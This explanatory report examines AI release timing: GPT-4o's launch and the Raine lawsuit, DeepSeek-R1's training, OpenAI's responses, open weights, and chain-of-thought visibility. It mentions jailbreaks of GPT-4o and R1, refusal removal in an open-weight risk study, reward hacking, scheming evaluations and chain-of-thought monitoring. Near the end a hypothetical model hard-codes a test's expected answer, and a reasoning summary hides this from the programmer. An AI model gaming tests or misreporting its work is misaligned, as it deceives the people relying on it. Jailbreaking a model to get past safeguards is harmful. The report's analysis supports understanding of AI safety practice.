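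The evidence that Google's conference determined the exact launch day is fairly good, although it comes from anonymous sources and the timing itself. It is much less clear when OpenAI would have launched without a Google conference that week. It might have picked another day in May or waited for months.

### The allegation in Raine v. OpenAI

The most specific public claim about the original date comes from *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a lawsuit that Matthew and Maria Raine filed in August against OpenAI and Sam Altman after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. The Raines allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged him and gave him information about methods. They also allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that spring that Google would unveil its new Gemini model on 14 May. They say he personally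 overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming.

If this is true, the launch could have been brought forward by up to 232 days, the time from 13 May to the end of the year. But the Raines give no source for the original plan. They make the claim "upon information and belief", which means they think it is true but have no first-hand knowledge of it. They quote no emails or plans from the time in the passage on the launch date.

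The lawyers sometimes claim more than their identifiable sources did. The Post reported a week of tests, while the lawyers describe "months of planned safety evaluation" compressed into a week. They write that the rushed launch triggered an exodus of safety researchers, starting with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who resigned the day after the launch. According to the Post, Sutskever had been absent from the company since Altman's reinstatement in November 2023. The lawyers also quote William Saunders, a former research engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had resigned in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o came out.

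The claim about the date could still be true. Jan Leike, who led a safety team with Sutskever, resigned days after the launch and complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The lawyers may also have information they chose not to cite.

Other plaintiffs have repeated the allegation. Fortune (2025) quotes it from a suit over a murder and suicide in Connecticut, and the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers also represent the Raines, included it in a press release about several more cases. The later suits may have copied the claim from the first one, so they do not independently confirm it.

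OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* reports that OpenAI and Altman entered a general denial and argued, among other things, that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and that he had misused it. A general denial disputes every allegation in a complaint, so it disputes those about the launch date without offering another account of how OpenAI chose the date. OpenAI's public statement from the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), discusses Adam's chats and circumstances but not the launch date. The Raines' side objected that OpenAI had ignored their evidence of a rushed launch,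 according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

The court has apparently not ruled on the allegation. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered Raine to proceed together with similar suits, over the family's opposition (Murphy, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). There were 33 coordinated cases by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible. If OpenAI has to hand over internal documents about the launch in one of these cases, and the documents become public, they could settle the question.

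Google's conference probably had its largest effect on the timing of GPT-4o's demonstration, because OpenAI showed the voice mode months before it was ready to release it. The text model was close to finished by April, and OpenAI had good commercial reasons to release it soon, since it was faster than the previous model and half the price for developers. The conference may therefore have brought that release forward by only a few days or weeks. The voice mode probably did not reach users any sooner, because OpenAI missed its own target of "the coming weeks" by several months.

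### Red teaming on both sides of the launch

OpenAI also recruited more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, to look for harms other than catastrophic risks, including fraud, bias, self-harm content and privacy violations. According to the system card, they had access to versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, so they began about ten weeks before the launch and were still working about six weeks after it.

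They worked in four phases:

- Ten people tried early versions that could hear and speak, one exchange at a time.
- Thirty people tested versions with the first safeguards, which could also take in images.
- Sixty-five people tested versions with better safeguards, which could also generate images.
- Sixty-five people talked to near-final versions in real time through the iPhone app, using the new voice mode.

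OpenAI does not date the phases, so it is unclear how many of these people had tested the model by 13 May. Much of the red teaming concerned speech, which OpenAI had not yet released, and this makes the overlap with the launch less worrying.

OpenAI has since described the red teaming in a way that hides its overlap with the launch. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a disclosure for an international reporting scheme, states that the company worked with more than 100 red teamers "before launching GPT-4o" and that they had access for "several months before deployment". This is accurate if "deployment" means the release of the voice mode, which the first customers received at the end of July. It is misleading for the text model, because red teamers had access for only a little over two months before launch and the total includes anyone who joined before late June.

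The extra time for voice seems to have been useful. In rare cases the model began imitating the user's voice. In one recording it shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice resembling the red teamer's. OpenAI added a classifier, a separate program that cuts off the output if the voice does not match an approved one. It caught every meaningful deviation in the company's internal tests. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse to identify people from their voices, and the rate of correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. Background noise, echoes and interruptions could also weaken the model's safeguards, and OpenAI still had no complete fix for this when it published the system card in August.

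It is harder to say whether a later launch would have prevented the harms that the Raines allege. The tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week did not cover conversations about suicide. The Raines point instead to figures that OpenAI published with its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025. On the company's tests for requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% on single questions but 73.5% on conversations with several turns. If OpenAI mainly ran single-question tests in 2024, as the complaint suggests, repeating them for another month would not have revealed the weakness. More time might have helped if staff had thought to design a better test.

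### From demonstration to use

People could use the text model immediately but waited up to ten months for other features that OpenAI showed or described on 13 May. Google's customers waited about as long for Astra's main feature.

| What the company presented | Shown | When outsiders could use or read it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text and image input | 13 May 2024 | 13 May 2024, starting with some paying users | None |
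| GPT-4o, new voice mode | 13 May 2024 | 30 July 2024 for a small trial group; 24 September for most paying users | 78 days; 134 days |
| GPT-4o, image generation | 13 May 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 316 days |
| GPT-4o system card | Not shown at the launch | 8 August 2024 | 87 days after the launch |
| Project Astra | 14 May 2024 | 13 August 2024 for Gemini Live, which offered voice only; spring 2025 for the live camera | 91 days; about 10 to 11 months |

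The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* notes that many users had expected the voice mode at launch because OpenAI's communications were confusing. OpenAI attributed the delay to safety testing. Google presented its own work a day after OpenAI, but gave its paying Android customers a conversational voice assistant six weeks before most of OpenAI's paying customers got one.

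OpenAI's written announcement of GPT-4o in May 2024 included examples from its image generator but gave them little prominence. The examples showed that the model could draw legible text and keep a character consistent from one picture to the next. Readers could not check how reliably it did so until March 2025.

### What outsiders could check

The release of the text model gave people who did not pay for ChatGPT some access to one of the best models available. They had been using GPT-3.5, which was older and weaker. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions that week, expected this to change public perceptions of AI considerably. Users also began finding faults straight away. One posted what he said was a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) four minutes into the demonstration. Another found that the model would name Barack Obama if his photograph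 was part of a collage, although it normally refused to identify people from pictures.

As with Bing's chatbot, users had the model before the system card. At the launch OpenAI announced that none of the model's risk ratings was above medium, but it did not publish the full tests behind the ratings until the card came out in August, when the public had been using the text model for almost three months. Zvi thought the ratings were probably right but still wanted more transparency about the process. In the card, OpenAI reported that some testers had talked to the model as if they had a bond with it, for example by saying "This is our last day together". OpenAI wrote that these cases seemed benign but that it needed to study emotional reliance over longer periods.

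Independent testing for dangerous abilities also came after the text version of GPT-4o was released. METR ran the model on 77 long tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity and compared its performance with that of people given various time limits. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning deceiving its developers well enough to do great harm. These assessments came too late to affect the launch of the text model, but they could have informed later decisions about the voice mode.

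Outsiders could mostly only watch demonstrations of the speech features. At the live event, competitors could see how quick and expressive OpenAI's assistant had become, along with a few weaknesses, such as the audio dropping out. But OpenAI had chosen the tasks. Zvi pointed out that the mathematics tutoring demonstration used a simple problem and a cooperative student, so it revealed little about how the model would handle a child who was really lost. He also thought Google had plausibly announced equivalents of most of what OpenAI had shown. Nobody could tell which company was ahead until people could use both products.

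From late September, ordinary customers could test the voice mode by talking to it. Systematic testing needs software that can run thousands of conversations, and OpenAI did not give developers' programs access to the speech technology until 1 October, 141 days after the demonstration. OpenAI showed journalists an AI agent phoning a fictional shop to order 400 chocolate-covered strawberries. Axios reported that executives seemed surprised when the journalists asked mostly about safeguards. OpenAI said it was not watermarking the AI's speech to make it detectable and would rely on terms of service that prohibit spam and fraud.

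## DeepSeek-R1 and the releases that followed it, 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a reasoning model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and published how it had trained it, whereas OpenAI had kept o1's weights and training methods secret. DeepSeek's app soon topped Apple's download chart, and shares of the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

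OpenAI's chief executive said openly that R1 would change the company's release schedule, which chief executives rarely do. People usually connect this promise with o3-mini, but that model already had a target date when R1 came out. DeepSeek probably had more influence on the open-weight language model that OpenAI released in August, its first since GPT-2.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1, opened it to the public and published its weights on the same day. The MIT licence on the weights lets people copy, change and sell them. DeepSeek also published a technical report and six smaller models, which it made by distillation, training other open-weight models on text generated by R1. It rated the two largest as level with OpenAI's o1-mini.

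People could use R1 for free on DeepSeek's website. Developers paid $0.55 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $2.19 per million it generated. OpenAI was charging $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek also let customers train other models on R1's answers, whereas OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' answers to build competing ones.

R1's reported training costs were also low. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek later said that turning its existing base model into R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. These sums cover computing time for the training runs but not salaries or earlier research. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to DeepSeek hype* (2025) claimed that DeepSeek used only 3% to 5% of the resources OpenAI needed for similar progress, but outsiders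 cannot check this because OpenAI has not published what o1 cost.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained to predict text but not to answer questions. The company first used reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of human reasoning, to turn it into an experimental model called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report, describes the procedure.

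The model writes 16 answers to a question with a checkable solution, such as a mathematics problem or a programming task. A simple program then scores each answer, giving one reward if the final result is correct or the code passes a set of tests, and another if the reasoning is between the required markers. The score does not depend on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network as the judge because models learn to exploit such judges during long training, a problem known as reward hacking.

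The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group. If an answer gets a reward *r*, its advantage is

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format, but only 4 are correct. The format reward is the same for all 16, so it cancels out. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A correct answer gets a larger advantage on a hard question, where few answers are correct, than on an easy one. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

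Two limits stop the model from changing too abruptly. The algorithm gives no extra credit for changing an answer's probability beyond a set ratio in one update, and it applies a small penalty as the model drifts from a recent copy of itself. The older method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

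DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The January version of the report gave the final score as 71.0%.) The model's answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and it suddenly started using the word "wait" far more often.

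R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes mixed Chinese with English, and did poorly at ordinary writing. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, so that the model learned to imitate them. The result followed instructions much better than R1-Zero, but scored only 59.0% on AIME.
2. It applied the same kind of reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the right language. This reward slightly reduced performance in separate tests, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the more readable text. The AIME score rose to 74.0%.
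3. It had the model write many answers, kept the best, and mixed them with examples of writing and other general tasks. Fine-tuning on the mixture, which had about 800,000 examples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), brought the score to 78.1%.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and safety. No simple program can score these, so DeepSeek trained neural networks to do it, using 66,000 pairs of answers for helpfulness and 106,000 prompts with labelled answers for safety. It used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use led to reward hacking. R1 finished with 79.8% on AIME.

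R1 scored less than two points above R1-Zero on AIME, so nearly all of its mathematical ability could have come from rewarding correct answers. The other training stages mostly made it more pleasant to use. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers to everyday requests with another model's, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 scored 87.6%.

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it did not release its training code or data, and the first version of its report omitted many of the settings another team would need to reproduce the model. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), included many of the missing details when *Nature* published it in September, almost eight months after the release.

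### What this revealed about OpenAI's methods

OpenAI had explained very little about how it trained o1, and it explained no more about o3-mini. In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI (2025) states that it trains its reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that they learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. It does not describe the algorithm, the rewards or the number of examples.

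Before R1, many researchers guessed that o1 relied on something more elaborate, such as a second model that graded every step of the reasoning, or a search through a tree of possible solutions like the ones game-playing programs use. DeepSeek reached similar scores without either. Other companies learned from this that they could leave out the hardest parts of what they thought they had to build.

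The best evidence that R1's training overlapped with o1's is a post by Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. A week after R1's release, he wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much a competitor had worked out, but he did not name the ideas, so OpenAI may have trained o1 differently.

OpenAI also suspected that DeepSeek had trained on ChatGPT's answers without permission. If it had, the published recipe might not work for a team that lacked such data. DeepSeek acknowledged in *DeepSeek-R1* that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied including them intentionally. Outsiders cannot check that denial from the weights, but they could test the recipe. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, spent less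 than $30 on computing to teach a small open-weight model from Alibaba, through reinforcement learning, to check its own work in a number game. The game was much simpler than the problems o1 could solve, but the experiment made it less likely that the method depended on something peculiar to DeepSeek's base model.

### Whether R1 moved o3-mini

Most of the evidence about o3-mini's schedule comes from dated public statements, several of which Altman made before R1 existed in public.

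| Date | Days from R1's release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | −31 | OpenAI previews o3 and o3-mini |
| 4 January 2025 | −16 | Outsiders begin trying to jailbreak a near-final o3-mini |
| 17 January | −3 | Altman announces that OpenAI has finalised a version |
| 20 January | 0 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 23 January | 3 | Altman promises o3-mini to free users |
| 26 January | 6 | Altman promises Plus customers 100 messages a day |
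| 27 January | 7 | Nvidia's shares fall 17% |
| 31 January | 11 | OpenAI releases o3-mini, with 150 messages a day for Plus |
| 2 February | 13 | OpenAI launches Deep Research for Pro customers |
| 25 February | 36 | Plus customers get Deep Research |

At the preview in December, Altman said OpenAI planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly after, according to Quartz. Goldman (2024) wrote the same day, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*, that OpenAI had not confirmed a public release date, so the end of January was only a target.

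OpenAI's timetable for o3-mini became much firmer on 17 January, when Altman thanked the outside safety researchers, announced that OpenAI had finalised a version, and wrote that it was "planning to ship in ~a couple of weeks". Windows Central's *It's very good* (2025) reproduces the whole post. OpenAI released o3-mini 14 days later.

The main evidence to the contrary is a Wired report that OpenAI brought o3-mini's release forward in response to R1. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) summarised the report on the day of the launch. The report may well be accurate. OpenAI could have planned internally to launch in the first week of February and moved the date up after Nvidia's shares fell, without contradicting anything Altman had said in public.

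Even so, R1 could have pulled o3-mini forward by at most about a week, unless OpenAI was going to miss its own target. If "a couple of weeks" could stretch to three, the latest date consistent with Altman's post was 7 February, a week after the actual launch. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, when is ChatGPT o3-mini coming out?* (2025) similarly noted on 30 January that a launch the following week would still fit the plan.

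It is also hard to find testing that OpenAI skipped because of R1. The near-final version had been open to attack in an online arena run by the security company Gray Swan for 16 days before R1 came out. The average attack succeeded 3.6% of the time, about as often as against o1-mini. OpenAI then made small improvements to the model without repeating the red teaming or two of its persuasion tests on the finished version. That left a gap in the testing, but Altman had already called a version final three days before R1's release. OpenAI also published the system card on launch day this time.

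The full o3 did not come early either. OpenAI released it on 16 April, 75 days after o3-mini, although it had been due "shortly after". Any evidence that Altman kept his promise to pull up releases has to come from other releases.

### Free access, usage limits and Deep Research

On 23 January, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini, their first reasoning model from OpenAI. It was still unclear whether they would be included when Windows Central covered his 17 January post. On 20 January, DeepSeek began offering a comparable model, R1, to everyone for free, which could easily have led OpenAI to include them.

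But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's 'o3-mini' is free for all users* (2025) covered the announcement four days before Nvidia's shares fell, so the market panic cannot explain the decision. OpenAI had also given free users GPT-4o the year before, and o3-mini was a small model designed to be cheap to run, so OpenAI might have made the same decision without DeepSeek. The timing makes some influence plausible, but there is no stronger evidence for it.

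OpenAI changed the usage limits twice. Altman had first promised customers of ChatGPT Plus, who pay $20 a month, "tons" of use. On 26 January he set the limit at 100 messages a day, saying that users had asked for more. By the launch five days later it was 150, triple what Plus customers had with o1-mini, according to OpenAI's release post (OpenAI (2025)). DeepSeek is a better explanation for the second increase than for the first, because the second came after Altman had promised a response to DeepSeek. But OpenAI could change the limit at any time, and outsiders learned little more from a higher limit than they would have from a lower one.

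Two days later OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for up to tens of minutes and writes a report with sources. OpenAI cannot have built it in the 13 days since R1's release, although The Washington Times (2025) called it OpenAI's answer to DeepSeek. The agent ran on a version of o3, and OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks, according to *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025). If a competitor inspired the product, it was more likely Google, which had released a research tool with the same name in December, according to Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent*.

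The launch date is harder to judge. OpenAI had shown the tool to officials in Washington days earlier, according to a New York Times report cited in *AI Daily* (de Sa-Mota, 2025). According to Dawn's *OpenAI announces new 'deep research' tool for ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI announced the tool publicly from Tokyo, where Altman was also announcing a joint venture with the investor SoftBank. Both facts suggest that OpenAI had planned the event.

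One sign of haste is that OpenAI launched its next agent, Deep Research, only for Pro customers, who pay $200 a month. Alongside the promise of 100 messages, Altman had assured Plus customers that they would get future agents as soon as they launched, according to Business Today's *OpenAI rolls out o3-mini AI model for free and paid ChatGPT users* (2025). They had to wait for Deep Research until 25 February, the same day that Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, linked to OpenAI's newly published safety documentation.

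Deep Research would have come out 23 days later if OpenAI had waited until it could keep that promise. This is a rough upper limit on how much the launch was moved up, and it assumes that the broken promise reflects a changed plan. OpenAI may instead have found that the agent was too expensive to offer more widely. Still, of everything OpenAI released in those two weeks, Deep Research is the most likely to have come out noticeably early.

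### Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max

The Chinese technology company Alibaba announced its Qwen2.5-Max model in late January, as China was stopping work for the Lunar New Year. Reuters called the timing unusual and took it as a sign of the pressure DeepSeek had put on its domestic competitors.

Alibaba's announcement of Qwen2.5-Max compared it with DeepSeek-V3, the conventional chatbot that DeepSeek had released in December, and reported better scores on several tests. It did not compare the model with R1, which is consistent with Alibaba having planned it as an answer to V3 and finished it before R1 appeared. Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5-Max on more than 20 trillion tokens, which would have taken far longer than the eight or nine days between R1's release and its own.

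R1 could have affected only the date of Alibaba's release, and even that is doubtful. Alibaba had released two other Qwen models in the preceding days, so it may just have been finishing its planned releases before the holiday. Waiting until people returned to work would have delayed the release by about a week. The evidence that R1 pulled the release forward is the timing and a journalist's interpretation of it.

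Alibaba also disclosed less than DeepSeek had. It offered Qwen2.5-Max through its website and API but did not publish the weights, although it had published the weights of many smaller Qwen models.

### Meta's Llama 4

Meta had been releasing open-weight Llama models since 2023, so it did not need DeepSeek's example to publish Llama 4. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had told investors in October 2024 that he expected the smaller Llama 4 models early in 2025. Meta released two of them, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April.

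R1 seems to have alarmed Meta. The Information, a technology news site, reported in January that Meta had set up several "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had made its models so cheaply. In early April it reported that Meta had delayed Llama 4 at least twice, partly because the model had done badly on reasoning and mathematics, and that Meta was borrowing some of DeepSeek's techniques. The reports rely on unnamed sources, but if they are right, DeepSeek probably delayed Llama 4 by raising the standard for new open-weight models.

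Meta may still have brought the final date forward. On 4 April The Information reported that the release was expected later that month, and Meta's conference for Llama developers on 29 April would have been a natural occasion. Instead, Meta launched the models on 5 April. When asked why it had chosen a weekend, Zuckerberg replied, "That's when it was ready." Meta may have wanted to get ahead of a competitor, but by then there were several it could have had in mind, and R1 had already been out for 75 days.

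The launch is mostly remembered for an argument about LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick, which put it in second place. Meta disclosed in the small print that the rating belonged to an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, which was different from the version people could download.

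LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The site also changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see what voters had preferred. The experimental version's answers were long, enthusiastic and full of emojis. The downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. A later study by Singh and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch, which let it choose the one that did best.

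Some people went further and accused Meta of training on the questions in other tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied this and attributed the uneven quality that users had noticed to faulty software at the companies hosting the model. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different versions for different tests and that the results "were fudged a little bit".

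No public evidence links Meta's use of a different version of Maverick on LMArena to pressure from DeepSeek. Releasing the weights mattered because people with their own copies could check within hours that the released model did not behave like the one on LMArena. If Meta had only hosted Maverick, it could have served the LMArena version to everyone or quietly replaced it.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

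On the day OpenAI released o3-mini, Altman answered questions on Reddit. Asked whether he would consider publishing more of the company's research, he replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025). He then said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing the strategy was not the company's highest priority, which headlines usually left out. He also expected OpenAI to keep a smaller lead than in previous years.

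Two months later, on 31 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months. He wrote that the company had been thinking about this for a long time, but that other priorities had taken precedence and "now it feels important to do".

Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model twice. In June he said that it would come later in the summer because the researchers had done something unexpected. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he delayed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned July launch.

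The extra testing addressed the risk that outsiders would retrain the model to cause harm, which a company can mostly ignore when it keeps the weights private. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI staff, acting as a well-funded attacker, trained the larger model to stop refusing requests and then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The result was still weaker than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "high" level of risk in both areas. In biology, it was slightly better than other companies' open-weight models on some tests. OpenAI concluded that releasing the model would add little to what attackers could already download. It could make this argument only because DeepSeek and others had already released open-weight models.

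The evidence that DeepSeek contributed to the release is good. Altman told CNBC in August that if OpenAI had not acted, people would mostly have built on Chinese open-source models. "That was a factor in our decision, for sure," he said, though not the only one. An executive has some reason to present a commercial decision as a service to his country, and by August the Chinese competition also included Alibaba and Moonshot AI. But Altman's account fits his earlier statements. In January, eleven days after R1's release, he was already under public pressure to make OpenAI more open, and by March he had committed the company to doing so.

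OpenAI had published no plan for an open-weight language model before R1, so there is no original release date to show how far R1 pulled gpt-oss forward. Without the Chinese models, OpenAI might have released gpt-oss a year later, or never. R1's largest effect on OpenAI was probably to change what it released, and gpt-oss came out more than six months after R1.

### What downloadable weights let people do

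A company can change a model it hosts between one request and the next, and OpenAI cautions in the o3-mini system card that the performance of the version in use may differ from its published results. Downloaded weights stay fixed, so two laboratories can run the same test on the same model years apart, without asking for permission or showing the developer their questions.

Researchers with R1's weights can also study its internal activity. As a model works, it turns each token into long lists of numbers, which researchers can record and change to see how the answer changes. In April 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire published tools trained on R1's internal activity to pick out patterns linked to particular behaviours, such as backtracking during a calculation. Outsiders could not do this with o1. The only reasoning they could see from o3-mini was the text OpenAI chose to show,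 which the company expanded slightly in February.

Weights also let people retrain a model. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original either refused or answered by repeating the Chinese government's position. People can remove safeguards the same way. DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that further training could undermine the safety of a public model, and that jailbroken versions of R1 could give more workable plans for making explosives than weaker models could.

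In its own safety evaluation, DeepSeek rated R1 alone as moderately safe, about level with GPT-4o, and rated it much higher with a "risk control system" that filters conversations. That system runs on DeepSeek's service, but anyone who downloads R1 can leave it out. Even the moderate rating may overstate R1's safety. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried a common jailbreaking technique on an updated R1, which complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models the center tested.

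The January report contained no comparable safety evaluation. DeepSeek added one to the peer-reviewed version almost eight months later. Until then, people could retrain and redistribute R1 but couldn't read its developer's assessment of the risks. GPT-4o's users had also waited for a system card, but OpenAI could have switched off or fixed that model during the wait.

DeepSeek could not recall R1 once people had downloaded it. By September, it had been downloaded 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Scientific American. If DeepSeek had found a serious fault, it could have taken down its page and published a better version, as it did with an update in May, but the old copies would have kept working. Changing the licence would not have removed them either, and someone planning a crime would probably ignore it. Altman cited the same problem when he postponed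 gpt-oss in July, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

Fewer people can inspect R1 than can download it. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of eight 80-gigabyte chips, a common AI server configuration. Most people who wanted to run something at home used the distilled models, some of which fit on a laptop. Those are different models trained to imitate R1, so people can learn little about the original's safety by testing them. OpenAI designed gpt-oss with these memory limits in mind, and the larger version runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

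DeepSeek published the model's weights but did not publish its training data, so anyone could examine the model, but the question of how much it had learned from ChatGPT stayed open. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes how DeepSeek let outside scientists question its work during the review for *Nature*, which few AI companies have done. The reviewers got clearer explanations of the data and the training, but they still had to take DeepSeek's word for what the data contained.

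## How much model reasoning became visible after DeepSeek-R1

Anyone who asked R1 a question on DeepSeek's website in January 2025 could read its reasoning, including false starts and reversals. People using OpenAI's o1 saw only a summary, because OpenAI chose not to show the raw chain of thought. Within three weeks of R1's release, OpenAI began showing more of its models' reasoning. Google and Anthropic both let people read raw reasoning for about three months that spring, but by the end of May both had switched to summaries.

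### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1 on 12 September, gives a safety reason and a competitive reason for hiding the model's chain of thought. OpenAI hoped to monitor the chain of thought, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. That works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI decided not to train the chain of thought to follow its policies or to please users. As a result, the chain of thought could contain things OpenAI would not allow in an answer, and the company did not want users to see it.

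OpenAI wrote much less about competition. It listed "competitive advantage" among the factors it had weighed but did not explain the term. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on reasoning it had invested in. As a developer who builds on these models, he was unhappy with the decision.

The safety argument explains why OpenAI didn't use the model's raw reasoning in training, but not why it kept that reasoning secret. OpenAI could have shown the reasoning and still kept it out of training, though that might have been hard to stick to, since the company would be tempted to train away embarrassing passages that customers kept posting. Showing the reasoning only to developers would have reduced that risk. Instead, OpenAI didn't give developers who used its API even a summary, which suggests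 that competition mattered a good deal.

Some outsiders had seen o1's raw reasoning. In the launch post, OpenAI included chains of thought for several difficult problems it had selected. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown also recalled showing the text live to people the company briefed before the launch. He said this was usually what convinced them that the model was important, as quoted in Mezha's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025).

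### The o3-mini change of 6 February 2025

When o3-mini came out at the end of January, it showed users the same kind of brief overview as o1. Developers found it hard to follow the model's logic and adjust their prompts, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025). On 6 February, 17 days after R1's release, OpenAI replaced the overview with a longer account, which it produced in three steps:

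1. The model writes its chain of thought freely.
2. A second pass over the raw text removes unsafe content and simplifies complicated ideas.
3. The user reads the result, a longer reasoning summary, translated into their own language where necessary.

OpenAI described the new version as a balance between letting the model "think freely" and giving people something organised to read, according to the news site iClarified. A spokesperson said the change would make the model's thinking easier to understand and give users more confidence in its answers.

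A summary can be accurate and still leave out what the reader most needs to know. Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair a booking system that fails one of its tests. In the raw chain of thought, the model suspects a problem with leap years, fails to find it, and decides to write in the expected answer for the one date the test uses. The summary might read, "I looked at how the system handles leap years and changed the date function so that the test passes." The programmer would not learn that the fault is still there. The omission need not be deliberate, because a special case for one date is the kind of detail that gets lost when a text is simplified.

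Brown wrote that the new text was not the raw chain of thought but was "a big step closer". iClarified thought it unfortunate that users still got a summary. TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* reported a backlash from users, although its writer, who had criticised the earlier version, welcomed the new one. One user found the reasoning funnier and more endearing than the "stiff response" that followed it.

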